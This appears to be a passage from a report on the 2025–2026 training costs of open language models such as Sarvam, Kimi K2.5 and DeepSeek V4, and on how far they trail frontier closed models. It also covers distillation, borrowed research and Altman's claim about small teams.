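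Sarvam describes its models as globally competitive "for their class", meaning among models of similar size. It also compared the 105-billion-parameter model with larger ones from the spring of 2025. On GPQA Diamond, Sarvam's model scored 78.7 percent, between Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet at 75.4 and OpenAI's o4-mini at 81.4. It beat both on a test of web research. But it fixed only 45 percent of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 67 and 68 percent for the two American models. On these results, Sarvam was at least nine months behind in software. It acknowledged that other companies were training their newest models with much larger budgets.

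Sarvam's strongest results are in Indian languages. It translated 110 prompts into 22 languages and had Google's Gemini 3 judge pairs of answers. The larger model won about 90 percent of the comparisons. Sarvam designed the test itself, so the result needs outside confirmation.

There is little independent evidence on the two models. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman’s viral ‘awkward’ moment hid the real shock* (2026) reported that the 105-billion-parameter model had beaten Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT. But that result, 84.3 percent on the olmOCR document-reading test, came from Sarvam Vision, which appears to be a separate model. Beating Google at one task would not show that Sarvam had matched it in general.

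In the interview *Sarvam AI can train competitive models for a fraction of Big Tech’s cost* (Padmanabhan, 2026), Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the company had trained "significantly useful models" with far fewer resources than people had thought necessary, and that technical progress kept lowering the cost. He rejected the idea that only a couple of companies would build language models for the whole world. But he gave no budget and called the field "capital intensive".

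Kumar is right that a small company can build useful models, and Altman agreed when he praised India's specialized models that same week. The two men disagree less than the headlines suggest, because Kumar wanted to get the technology to ordinary Indians, not to catch up with the United States or China.

BharatGen, a publicly funded project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has a similar aim. Its Param 2 model has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages, according to Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026). BharatGen designed the model for government services, health care, farming and education.

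### What open models cost in 2026

Two tiny open models from 2026 have published costs. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model trained on gaming graphics cards for $6,891 and compares it with a small model that China's Alibaba released in 2024. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-language project that cost about $13,900, not counting the developers' time or the machines they already owned. The project's base model did little better than chance on tests of general knowledge.

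Larger models with published training times are older. The government guide *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, a model with 32 billion parameters. In Sarvam's comparison, Olmo 3.1 scored 57.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, slightly below V3's 2024 score. The guide also lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million.

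Models without a published cost can be compared by their estimated training computation, which Epoch AI lists beside scores on its Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The cost column is based on an assumed $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Approximate cost | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | $7 million | 140.8 |
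| GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $93 million | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | $6 million | 146.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, closed) | December 2025 | No estimate | – | 153.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million | 148.2 |

These costs are rough estimates. The formula gives $7 million for gpt-oss, but the model's published hours suggest $4.2 million. Under Denain and Wu's less favorable assumptions, Kimi K2.5 could have cost as much as $32 million. Epoch AI also labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

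Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, may be the best 2026 example against Altman's claim. Its final training run may have cost less than $10 million, yet it scored within two points of GPT-5, which was less than six months old. But the frontier had already moved to GPT-5.2, which scored more than five points higher than Kimi. Kimi's score was closer to that of o3, from April 2025.

Still, a lag of six to nine months is much shorter than the 2.3 years that the trends in training costs implied for a $10 million run. That calculation didn't allow for how much a follower can copy from the leaders.

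DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, probably cost more. The larger version uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to Kili Technology, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder. Training it would therefore take about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as V3. That would cost about $14 million on the table's assumptions, or $16 million if DeepSeek used its chips only as efficiently as it did for V3.

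Even so, V4 did not reach the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that the model trailed the best models by "approximately three to six months" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* praises the model but says the gap feels longer.

In its latest overall estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI said the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Stewart reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later, longer estimates for particular skills: six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

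The four-month figure may also understate the gap. It corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The figure measures the lag of open models, and some of their developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so it doesn't show how far behind cheap models are.

### How followers save money

Companies that start later can use methods that others paid to discover. Sarvam trained its models from scratch, but the larger one uses the compressed key-value cache that DeepSeek introduced, and Sarvam's reinforcement learning system builds on the method behind DeepSeek's R1.

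A team can save more by starting with a finished model. The Agaram developers also adapted one of Google's open Gemma models, and it answered more everyday Tamil questions well than the model they had trained from scratch. They caution that the models differed in too many ways to identify the cause. One likely reason is that Google had trained Gemma on much more text.

Distillation can be cheaper still. DeepSeek used R1 to create about 800,000 examples (some 4.3 billion tokens) and trained several existing open models on them. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME, compared with 79.8 for R1 and 63.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini. By the table's arithmetic, this training would have cost about $3,000, excluding the cost of developing R1 and the existing model it was used to train.

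Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computation needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings are larger for narrow skills, such as competition mathematics. Small models also can't learn everything through distillation. The smallest one DeepSeek trained this way, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 percent on AIME.

DW reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has accused Chinese companies of distilling without permission, and that the White House warned in April of copying on an "industrial scale". Beijing calls the accusations baseless. DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such answers deliberately. If so, V3 benefited from OpenAI's spending without DeepSeek having to query OpenAI's models.

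A narrow aim also reduces the cost. Sarvam designed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, to use fewer tokens for Indian languages. *AI's Never Just One Thing* collects training costs for many kinds of AI and finds that most approaches need far less computing than the largest companies' publicity suggests. Some specialized models outperform those companies' models at commercially or scientifically important tasks.

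### Whether borrowed progress counts

Every developer uses other people's research, so doing so can't disqualify a cheap model. OpenAI's models depend on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Counting decades of earlier work in DeepSeek's costs but not in OpenAI's would be unfair.

The same standard has to apply to OpenAI, however. If R1's cost is counted as $294,000, leaving out the cost of V3, then o1's cost is only that of OpenAI's extra training on top of GPT-4o, which may also have been less than $10 million. If so, OpenAI disproved Altman's claim before DeepSeek did, but few people would say that OpenAI built o1 for less than $10 million.

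Distillation depends on someone else's stronger model. A team that distills a current frontier model will fall further behind the frontier while it trains its own. This supports Altman's 2023 claim that a small team couldn't compete with OpenAI, even if that team can build an excellent model.

For a government or business that just needs a capable model, it doesn't matter who paid for the earlier work, because open models already exist and $10 million is enough to adapt one to local languages or a particular industry. Access to future models is less secure, because the leading companies can keep their strongest models private and open developers can stop releasing theirs. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently moved toward closed releases and Meta has wavered over whether to keep its new models open.
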